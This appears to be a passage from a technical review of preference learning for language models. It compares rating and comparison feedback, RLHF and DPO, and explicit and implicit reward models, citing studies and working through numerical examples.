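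Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values in three tasks from five people's answers in each format. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The researchers advise developers to try both formats on a few items with known answers and measure the noise. This is difficult with language model responses because their true quality is rarely known.

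More detailed answers can also make a ranking worse. In simulations and on one real dataset, *When Less Is More* (2025) found that reducing graded comparisons to simple choices between two items gave more accurate rankings when the algorithm added up each item's results.

### How often the two formats contradict each other

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both formats for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen people rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three people's answers for each item. They also had GPT-3.5 judge about 42,000 pairs in both formats:

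| Result by ratings and by comparison | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs, though most of these disagreements are pairs that tie in only one format. The agreement of about 40% is still weak, because two unrelated formats would have agreed on 33% of pairs by chance, given how often people reported each result.

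Some of the disagreement would also occur within a single format. When a fourth person compared a pair, their answer matched the combined answer of the other three 62.7% of the time, with a tie on only one side counted as half a match. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons matched 63.1% of the time. The formats may still differ, since three people's combined answer should be more stable than one person's, but these figures don't establish that. The inconsistency rate hardly changed when the researchers combined different sets of three annotators. This doesn't rule out noise, because noise of a constant size would also give a stable rate.

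Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement. Their annotators rated both responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly or much better. The correlation between the strength of preference and the difference in ratings was 0.90. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, so comparisons picked up differences that the five-point scale missed. The correlation is probably higher than in most datasets, because the same people gave both judgments one after the other and the researchers kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair.

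They then trained reward models on each format, starting from the same language model with 70 billion parameters:

| Training | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings, with squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

RewardBench has 2,985 items, so the difference between 93.0 and 92.7 could easily be due to chance. It also checks only which of two responses gets the higher reward, so the scores don't show whether the models agree on how much better one response is than the other.

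Weighting comparisons by strength changes what the reward model learns, even with unlimited data. The weighted loss counts a comparison once for "slightly better", twice for "better" and three times for "much better". Suppose 70% of people find A slightly better and 30% find B much better. If a developer trains on every answer, the usual loss gives A a preference probability of 0.7. The weighted loss gives A 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or 0.44, so the reward model ranks B higher.

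More recently, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports widespread inconsistency between AI judges' scores and comparisons in every model it tested, especially on its harder questions, where human annotators were inconsistent too. Noise and coarse scales explain at least part of this. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges scored the same response ten times, and at least a fifth of the scores differed from the most frequent one. The judges also gave most responses high scores, which made ties common.

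### What annotators pay attention to

Ratings and comparisons can disagree even with unlimited data if the format changes what people look for. Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate responses from 1 to 7 with both responses in view. These ratings picked a different winner than separate ratings did in 58% of pairs, so switching from a scale to a choice can't be the only cause of the inconsistency. *MENLO* (2025) found that AI judges with a detailed grading guide still graded more accurately when they saw both responses. The preferences implied by their grades became up to 18 percentage points more accurate.

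Seeing both responses can also introduce a bias. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on responses with added features that the judges liked but that were irrelevant to quality. These features flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of absolute scores. This may be partly because a small shift can reverse a close comparison without changing a score. But if irrelevant features consistently push comparisons in one direction, collecting more comparisons won't remove the bias.

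The evidence about people is weaker. Bansal and colleagues write that people who rated responses favored dense ones, while people who compared responses cared more about accuracy. But in one of their examples, the people comparing liked the denser response and the people rating penalized it.

They also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate was 39.2% for the ratings model and 45.1% for the comparisons model, up from 33.9% for a random pick. When people rated the responses instead, the gains over a random pick were 5.0 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the comparisons model. Each reward model beat the other when people used the format it had learned from, as one would expect if the formats reward different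 qualities. But the test used 553 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to two points, and the pattern could be due to chance.

### Populations with different preferences

The limits can also differ if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose 60% of people value response A at 8 and B at 5, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The averages are 4.8 for A and 7 for B, so with unlimited ratings a reward model ranks B higher. If each person's choices follow Bradley-Terry with these values, 57% of comparisons favor A, and a reward model trained on comparisons ranks A higher. A population in which everyone valued A 0.29 more than B would produce the same 57%, and collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of that percentage more precise.

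*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably recover the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that Bradley-Terry training instead orders responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses people compared them with.

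Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a trained policy can fall short by dividing the best achievable average utility by the policy's average utility. In the worst case, this ratio is at least about β for both RLHF and DPO, where β describes how decisively people choose the option they value more. With β = 10, the policy might deliver only a tenth of the achievable utility. The ratio can be far larger if training also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. The best method that uses comparisons reduces the worst-case ratio to about β/2.

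Ratings solve this problem only if people use the scale in the same way. Averaging gives more influence to people who often choose the ends of the scale, whether or not they care more than others.

### The argument for cardinal feedback

Feedback is *ordinal* if it records only which response is better, and *cardinal* if it also records how much better. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that alignment needs cardinal feedback even if a developer wants to satisfy only one person.

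Suppose one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another model writes more elegantly on a second prompt. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares mostly about safety and the other mostly about style, so they want different models. They answer every comparison the same way, so an algorithm given only their answers must choose the same model for both. One of them gets the wrong model, no matter how many comparisons they make.

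The theorem assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. Under Bradley-Terry, choices are random, and the size of the reward gap can be inferred from their frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum reply that nearly everyone would reject both an obvious typo and dangerous medical advice, so the two frequencies are almost equal even though the medical advice is far worse. This is a good objection. They also argue that Bradley-Terry implies a logistic distribution of preference strengths across a dataset, which real strengths don't follow. But the logistic curve describes the randomness of each choice and doesn't restrict how reward gaps vary from pair to pair.

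Annotators gave cardinal feedback by stating how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. This took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. The resulting dataset has about 25,000 judgments. A modified version of DPO then trains the policy so that its implied reward gaps match these amounts.

In the paper's most direct test, annotators judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. The payment method selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that payments contain information about priorities that choices lack, at least when people can consider all the prompts together.

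A second experiment used a reward model's exact reward gaps in place of payments. The new method reached a higher average reward after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The reward gaps had no human noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster a model would learn from people's payments.

A third experiment trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the real payments:

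| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two methods were about equally accurate overall. Training on payments did better on the more important pairs and worse on style, as expected if the two methods have different targets.

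Payments also have problems. The annotators didn't spend real money, and wealthier people may name larger sums. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of that annotator's payments, which makes annotators comparable but also removes any real difference in how strongly they care overall. Annotators also won't offer to pay to fix a medical error they don't notice. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026), an economics paper, analyzes a related measure, the amount someone would accept to switch from their chosen option. In its model, where preferences are fixed, this amount reflects how well the person understands the problem.

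Other researchers defend comparisons or propose different remedies. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that ordinary preference training already learns some preference strength, partly because a single reward function has to fit all the comparisons. This weakens Whitfill and Slocum's further objection that most datasets have only one comparison per pair, since a model can estimate frequencies from similar pairs. It doesn't help with the typo and the medical error, where the frequencies are the same. *GOPO* (2026) accepts that comparisons reveal mainly an order, and trains the policy on the ranks of the rewards without using their size. In contrast, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) found that training image generators on full reward scores beat training them on the winner alone on all five measures. Using the size of a reward should help only if the size is reliable.

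### Telling noise from a difference in target

A developer can find out whether two formats have different limits by collecting both for the same pairs, with several randomly assigned annotators in each. Let x and y be the average answers for a pair in the two formats, on a common scale, with m annotators each. If single answers have variances v₁ and v₂, then

expected (x − y)² = (difference between the limits)² + (v₁ + v₂)/m.

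Only the last term shrinks as m grows. For example, if the answers are yes or no and the limits are 0.7 and 0.6, the squared difference between the limits is 0.01. With five annotators per format, the noise term is 0.09, which would almost completely hide the difference. The noise term falls to 0.009 with 50 annotators per format and 0.0009 with 500.

The developer can correct for the noise without 500 annotators per pair. If two separate groups of m people use the same format, their results differ only by chance, and the expected squared difference is 2v/m. The average of this quantity over the two formats equals the noise term, so the developer can subtract it. The corrected value is too noisy to use for a single pair, but its average over thousands of pairs can be precise even with a few annotators per pair.

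Any remaining disagreement between ratings and comparisons may be only a difference in scale, because rating gaps and shares of choices have different units. Opposite winners are clearer evidence that the formats have different targets. If every response has one true score, both formats must choose the same winner once there are enough annotators. For a pair where 70% of people prefer A, a majority of five people chooses B 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so only 2% of the time. If the share of pairs with opposite winners levels off well above zero as the number of annotators grows, the formats have different targets. Nearly tied pairs can keep switching winners for a long time, so the developer should check that the remaining contradictions include pairs with a clear winner in each format.

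To find the cause, the developer can ask the same people for ratings and comparisons a few days apart, so that they don't just repeat their first answers. If each person's two answers agree but the overall results don't, as in the 60%/40% example, the difference comes from how strongly people care. If people contradict themselves more often when the format changes than when it stays the same, the format is changing their judgment.

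*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) proposes a way to test whether each item has one true score using only comparisons. The test measures how often results are circular, meaning that a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, this rate falls as items are added, because most pairs of items then have scores that are far apart. When AI judges decided which homeless people should get help first, the rate stayed roughly constant. This is weak evidence against a single score, because the rate can also stay constant when each item has one true score, if new items fall within the existing range of scores instead of extending it.

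## A reward model with reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimization

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer fits a reward model to comparisons and then trains the policy to earn high rewards from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the same comparisons. The two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, but in experiments RLHF often produces a better one, even when both start from the same model and use the same data.

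### How DPO removes the reward model

RLHF starts from a reference model π₀, usually a language model that developers have already trained on example answers. For each prompt, its second stage looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β KL(π‖π₀),

where the average is over the responses that π writes. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, because the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

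If π can be any probability distribution, the best policy has a simple formula:

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model writes response A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, and A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's, so 70% of people prefer A. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of A by e^1.7, or about 5.5, so the best policy writes A 58% of the time.

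Z is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute for a language model. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided this step by solving the formula for the reward:

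r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, and the predicted probability that people prefer A to B becomes

σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))).

DPO trains the policy with cross-entropy on this prediction. The quantity β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the policy's *implicit reward*. In the example, a policy that writes A 58% of the time has log ratios of 1.06 for A and −0.64 for B. Half the difference between these log ratios is 0.85, which equals the true reward gap.

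Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step is larger if the implicit reward ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

They also prove that implicit rewards can represent any reward function, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect preferences or the best policy. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same population optimum when comparisons are unlimited and cover all responses, and the policy is unrestricted.

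### Limited data alone does not separate them

If A wins seven of ten comparisons in the example, a reward model learns a gap of 0.85, and reinforcement learning then produces a policy that writes A 58% of the time. DPO reaches the same policy in one step. If A happens to win only five, both methods learn a gap of zero and leave the reference model unchanged.

Swamy and colleagues prove this agreement for any dataset, given exact optimization and matching reward and policy classes. The basic theorem has no reference model, and its penalty only keeps the policy's choices varied. With a reference model, the theorem also requires the policy class to contain the best-fitting of all possible policies. A language model cannot meet this condition if every pair has one label and no response appears in two pairs, because the best-fitting policy then never writes a rejected response, while a language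 model gives every response some probability.

The theorem makes the success of RLHF puzzling. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and the responses the policy writes during reinforcement learning contain no new human judgments. If RLHF works better, some condition of the theorem must fail.

### Reward and policy classes that are too small

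Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, examine what happens if the reward models or the policies can't express the truth. They assume unlimited data and exact optimization, and score each policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward:

| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | Both methods are optimal | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
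| **Reward class does not contain it** | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win, but they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

An example with three responses shows how DPO can do worse than a reward model with reinforcement learning. A and B have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference model writes each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and writes A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore make C rare only by favoring A over B or B over A.

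With β = 0.1, the best policies write A almost always or B almost always, and score 0.89. RLHF with the true reward finds one of these policies. DPO instead has to match people's preferences for each pair. People are indifferent between A and B, which pulls θ toward zero. Their preference for A over C pushes θ up as strongly as their preference for B over C pushes it down. DPO therefore leaves θ at zero, where the policy still writes C a third of the time and scores 0.67.

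DPO does better if the restriction applies to the reward model instead. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model has to score C halfway between A and B. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF leaves the reference model unchanged and the score is 0.67. DPO trains the model to write A half the time and B the other half, which scores 0.96.

Developers can face either situation. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the reward model could plausibly be too simple. But the best policy may be much more complicated than the reward.

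Shi and colleagues tested these predictions by training GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, to give harmless answers. They used another model's score as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO when only the policy was weakened, and worse when only the reward model was. DPO also did better when both were weakened, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. The experiments used an online version of DPO, which trains on the policy's own new responses, so they don't directly test ordinary DPO.

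### Which pairs people compare

A policy class that is too small also makes DPO sensitive to the choice of pairs. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO picks the implicit reward closest to the true one, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the policy class can express the true reward, these weights don't matter. Otherwise, they can determine which response the policy favors.

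Their example uses the same one-number policy as above, but with rewards of 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between A and C, and β = 1. DPO fits the gap of 1 between their rewards by setting θ to 1. The policy then writes A 67% of the time, C 24% and B, the best response, 9%. The average reward falls from 2, the average for picking a response at random, to 1.85. RLHF with the true reward would set θ to about −1, so the policy would write B 67% of the time and the average reward would rise to 2.42.

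DPO favors A over B whenever comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65% of the data and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. More data in the same proportions doesn't help. RLHF avoids this error only if the data includes enough comparisons with B for its reward model to learn B's reward. If a dataset is small and nearly all its comparisons are between A and C, B's reward would remain uncertain.

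Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty limits them to values that wouldn't change the result of RLHF. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

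These large improvements fit the theory but don't prove it, because two free numbers per comparison could also compensate for errors in the labels, which would help even if the policy class were large enough. The tests compared AuxDPO with other versions of DPO but not with RLHF, which it is meant to imitate.

### Why a policy has more to learn

A reward model scores a finished response. A language model has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so a good choice depends on what is likely to follow. In the best policy, each token has a value q, and the policy multiplies the reference model's probability for the token by e^(q/β), up to a constant. The q of the last token is the reward of the whole response. For any earlier token,

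q = β log(average of e^(q′/β)),

where q′ is the value of the next token and the average is over the tokens that the reference model would write next.

Suppose a response opens with "Yes" or "No" and continues with an explanation. The opening doesn't affect the reward, which is 2 for a clear explanation and 0 for a confusing one. The reference model writes a clear explanation 90% of the time after "Yes" and 10% of the time after "No". With β = 1, the value of "Yes" is log(0.9e² + 0.1), or 1.91, and the value of "No" is 0.49. The best policy therefore multiplies the odds of "Yes" by about four.

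A reward model only has to recognize clear explanations. A policy trained with DPO also has to learn the gap of 1.42 between the openings, which depends on how the reference model tends to continue them. In a long response, the policy has to learn such a value at every token.

This can make a simple learning problem complicated. Shi and colleagues analyze two-token responses in which the first token has d features, only k of which affect the reward directly. The second token also contributes to the reward, and its average contribution can depend on all d features of the first. The reward model's weights for the first token are therefore sparse, but the policy's are not.

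### How many comparisons sparsity saves

In an earlier paper, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods by the number of parameters each has to estimate. For linear rewards with d_R parameters, policies with d_P parameters and n comparisons, the loss of reward due to limited data is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. If the developer sets β to √(d_P/n), DPO's rate becomes √(d_P/n), so the method with fewer parameters has the advantage. They also found that if no linear function matches the true reward, RLHF has an extra error that more data doesn't remove, while a DPO developer can shrink the corresponding error by lowering β as the data grow.

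With equal numbers of parameters, these rates give neither method an advantage. Shi and colleagues show that sparsity can still create one. They measure error as the average squared difference between the true and the learned reward gaps. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the error is

- at least d/n for DPO, once n is at least about d²
- at most k log d / n for a reward model fitted with a method that looks for sparse solutions.

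With d = 100 features, k = 5 relevant ones and n = 100,000 comparisons, these are 0.001 for DPO and 0.00023 for the reward model. DPO would need over four times as many comparisons to match the reward model's error.

The faster rate requires an estimator that allows at most k nonzero weights. Finding the best weights can mean searching through every set of five features, and there are about 75 million such sets here. A more practical estimator penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, but Shi and colleagues prove only a rate of √(k log d / n) for it. In the example this is 0.015, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The practical estimator's rate is lower than DPO's d/n only if n is below d²/(k log d), or about 430 comparisons, and the lower bound for DPO doesn't apply to so few. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator, although the estimator's true error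 may be smaller than the bound.

Ordinary reward model training doesn't limit the number of nonzero weights. As in sparse logistic regression with hard labels, the advantage depends on an inductive bias that suits the problem. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a pretrained model's features were enough for an effective reward model, so assuming sparsity is at least reasonable.

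A better reward estimate also doesn't guarantee a better policy. Shi and colleagues prove that the policy's loss compared with the best policy is at most √(k log d / n) · √d for RLHF and at least d²/n for DPO. In the example, these bounds are 0.15 and 0.1, so either policy could be better. Ignoring constants, the bounds show an advantage for RLHF only with roughly 10,000 to 43,000 comparisons. The proof covers two-token responses and treats the weights for the second token as known.

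The experiments with language models don't require these assumptions. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 human preferences, once with DPO and once as a reward model, from the same starting point. They did this separately for preferences about which answer was better and about which was safer. In both cases, the reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. They used ordinary training, not a sparse estimator, so the result supports the general claim that rewards are easier to learn than policies but doesn't show that sparsity is the reason. The experiments also measured only how accurately the two models judge answers, not the quality of the answers they write.

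### Experiments with summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested the policies' writing in an experiment designed to meet the conditions of their theorem as closely as possible. They trained Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize online posts, using human comparisons of summaries. They trained one policy on the comparisons with ordinary DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and paired the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. They then trained the policy on these pairs with the same DPO loss, so both policies had the same optimizer, as well as the same starting model and number of training steps.

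With GPT-4o as the judge, the second policy's summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher. A round of this training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without additional human data.

The researchers checked several explanations:

- **More training data.** Adding new posts nearly tripled the number of pairs that the reward model labeled, but barely improved the win rate.
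- **More varied comparisons.** Reward models might benefit more than policies from data that come from many different models. But the reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons were between summaries from a single model.
- **A different penalty.** Both policies had the same penalty for leaving their starting point, so this can't explain the gap.

The models did differ in how well they judged summaries. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out human comparisons better than one that had to add up the log probabilities of individual tokens, and DPO's implicit reward was worse still. The models ranked in the same order at picking the best of many summaries.

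Swamy and colleagues think this happens because judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Neural networks tend to find simple functions first, so a reward model trained on limited data learns a simple reward. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. They prove that DPO would give the same result as RLHF if it could search only the smaller set, provided that the policies in that set and the simple rewards match exactly. Nobody knows a convenient way to restrict the search like this without training a reward model first.

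This doesn't contradict their equivalence theorem, which assumes exact optimization. Two classes can express the same reward functions but differ in which ones are easy to find, and that difference doesn't affect the result when optimization is exact.

Two experiments tested this explanation by making writing as easy as judging. In one, the summaries had only two words, so there was little to plan, and the reward model improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was the overlap with a reference summary written by a person. Anyone who knows the reference well enough to score by it can also copy it. Here the reward model gave no improvement, although the policy could still improve, since another pass of ordinary DPO gave a small gain.

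These are good tests because the explanation predicted both results, and either could have come out differently. But two-word summaries also leave less room for any method to improve, and AI judgments replaced the human ones. Some researchers dispute the explanation, partly because DPO's implicit rewards also become less accurate when someone merely rewords the responses.

According to the explanation, the reward model's advantage should vanish with unlimited data. In the experiments, the advantage stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset. This is compatible with the explanation if even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy, but it leaves the prediction untested.

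### Responses missing from the data

RLHF and DPO also differ in how they treat responses that nobody compared. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three responses. A beats B in the data, C never appears there, and the reference model never writes C. A policy that writes A 10% of the time, B never and C 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. RLHF can't produce this policy, because the penalty for writing C would be infinite.

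The same property allows DPO to lower the probabilities of both responses in a pair, as long as the rejected one's falls further. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can be desirable. If the dataset contains only mediocre responses, a policy has to move probability away from all of them to reach better ones. Whether that probability goes to better or worse responses depends on how the network generalizes.

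Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the reference model gives enough probability to every response that any policy in the class might produce. For RLHF, it is enough that the reference model does this for policies that stay close to it, because RLHF uses the policy's own responses to measure and penalize its drift from the reference model.

The penalty doesn't make RLHF safe from errors in the reward model. A real language model gives every response some probability. If the reference model writes C 0.1% of the time and β = 0.1, a reward model that overrates C by 0.91 compared with the other responses is enough to make the best policy write C 90% of the time.

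DPO can also use the penalty if the developer has the policy write responses during training. These responses don't need labels, because calculating the penalty requires only the two models' probabilities. Song and colleagues call this combination HyPO and found that it beat DPO at summarization and general chat. It didn't fully close the gap with methods that use a reward model, which is one reason Swamy and colleagues looked for another explanation.

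### What online data changes

In ordinary, offline DPO, the responses are fixed before training, so they become less like what the policy would write as it improves. In online DPO, the policy writes new responses during training, and a person, a reward model or an automatic checker labels them.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much this matters. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary user requests, where a reward model scored the responses. They compared DPO with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The table gives accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses to general instructions:

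| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new responses every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Online DPO did about as well as GRPO in mathematics and better on AlpacaEval, so the poor results of offline DPO came mostly from its fixed responses, not from the DPO loss. For mathematics, even switching to the latest policy only every 100 steps was enough, giving 58.9%. This lets many machines generate responses in parallel while training continues.

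However, online DPO in these experiments needed a reward model or a checker throughout, so it lost one of DPO's main attractions and was closer to RLHF with a different optimizer. Offline DPO also got its labels from the reward model or checker, but only once, while online DPO kept getting new ones. So the comparison shows the value of new labeled responses, but doesn't test whether rewards are easier to learn than policies.

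New comparisons labeled by people could help further. Shi and colleagues prove that when the reward and policy classes are equally restricted, online DPO with true preferences can beat both RLHF and offline DPO, because it fits the preferences best on the responses the current policy tends to produce. But in some cases where the policy class is too small, online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even if the developer chooses the pairs by a method designed to match the RLHF objective.

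New responses may also add little if they are poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyzes training in which the preferred responses are fixed and the policy generates only the rejected ones. This closely resembles ordinary imitation of the preferred responses, so the quality of the preferred responses matters most.

### When DPO is the better choice

DPO's main advantage is simplicity. RLHF requires a separate reward model, and the policy has to generate responses during training, which takes much of the computing time. Many versions of PPO also train a model to predict future rewards. Offline DPO requires only the policy, the reference model and a dataset, and a developer can run it like any other supervised training.

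Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and did at least as well in summarization and simple dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak reward model, based on GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes through the data, hurt PPO's results in the sentiment test. That would make the test an example of the case where DPO should outperform PPO. A developer who can't train a good reward model has the same reason to prefer DPO.

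The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recommends DPO when the policy is expressive enough to capture the preferences, and a separate reward model when data are scarce or the models are likely to be misspecified. But if the reward model is misspecified, that is a reason to use DPO.

Developers often combine the methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes DPO on pairs in which a strong model wrote the preferred response and a much weaker one wrote the rejected response. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers gave better overall results after this DPO stage than without it. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes reasoning models trained first with reinforcement learning and then with online DPO, in which a reward model scored the final answers without the reasoning that led to them.

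## Explicit and implicit reward models

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because its implicit reward gives every response a score. A developer with a set of comparisons can therefore train an *explicit* reward model, or run DPO and use the resulting *implicit* one. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues noted that the implicit model can approximate the explicit one in the limit, but questioned how well it generalizes.

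Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated why implicit reward models often rank responses less accurately than explicit ones. In their experiments, both kinds start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so they differ only in the formula for the reward.

### Two formulas for the same network

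As a language model reads a text, it computes a *hidden representation* h at each token, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers that summarizes the text so far. To predict the next token, it multiplies h by a separate row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

An explicit reward model replaces all these rows with a single list of weights, u, and applies it once, at the end of the response y:

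r(y) = u·h(y).

An implicit reward model keeps the rows and uses the implicit reward from DPO, with the starting model as π₀:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

If the network is flexible enough, both formulas can express any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect comparisons. The two reward models therefore agree on the preference probability for every pair at the population optimum.

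### How one comparison changes other rewards

A training step on one pair of responses also changes the rewards the model gives to responses outside the training data, and this determines how the model generalizes. Razin and colleagues calculate the change for a small step, assuming the hidden representations stay fixed and only the output weights change.

In the explicit model, a step on a pair where A beats B moves u in the direction h(A) − h(B). The reward of any other response y then changes by

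ηg h(y)·(h(A) − h(B)),

where η is the step size and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, and it is (1, 0.2) for A, (−1, 0.2) for B and (0.9, 0.3) for a paraphrase of A. The difference h(A) − h(B) is (2, 0), so the paraphrase gains 1.8 units of reward for every 2 that A gains. The words of the paraphrase matter only through its representation, and the representations of pretrained models largely reflect meaning.

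In the implicit model, the wording of an answer directly affects its reward. Suppose a question has one-word answers, and the model gives 40% to "yes", 30% to "sure", 20% to "no" and 10% to everything else. An annotator prefers "yes" to "no". The training step raises the score of "yes", lowers the score of "no" by the same amount and leaves the score of "sure" unchanged. If the amount is 0.5, the probability of "yes" rises to 56% and that of "no" falls to 10%. Because probabilities must add up to one, "sure" falls to 25%, and its reward falls too, although it means the same as the preferred answer. If "no" had started out sufficiently more likely than "yes", the probability and reward of "sure" would have risen.

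For longer responses, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, with one token from the training response and one from the new response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two preceding texts, multiplied by a coefficient. If a is the training token and b the new one, and p and q are the model's next-token probabilities at their positions, the coefficient is

ρ = (1 if a = b, otherwise 0) − p(b) − q(a) + Σᵥ p(v)q(v).

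The sum for the preferred response is added, and the sum for the rejected response is subtracted. ρ is positive if the tokens match and can be negative if they differ, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. Suppose the model gives "great" and "excellent" 45% each at both positions, and a third word 10%. If the preferred response contains "great", ρ is about 0.5 for a new response with "great" and about −0.5 for one with "excellent". By the same logic, a new response can gain reward by using synonyms of the words in a rejected response.

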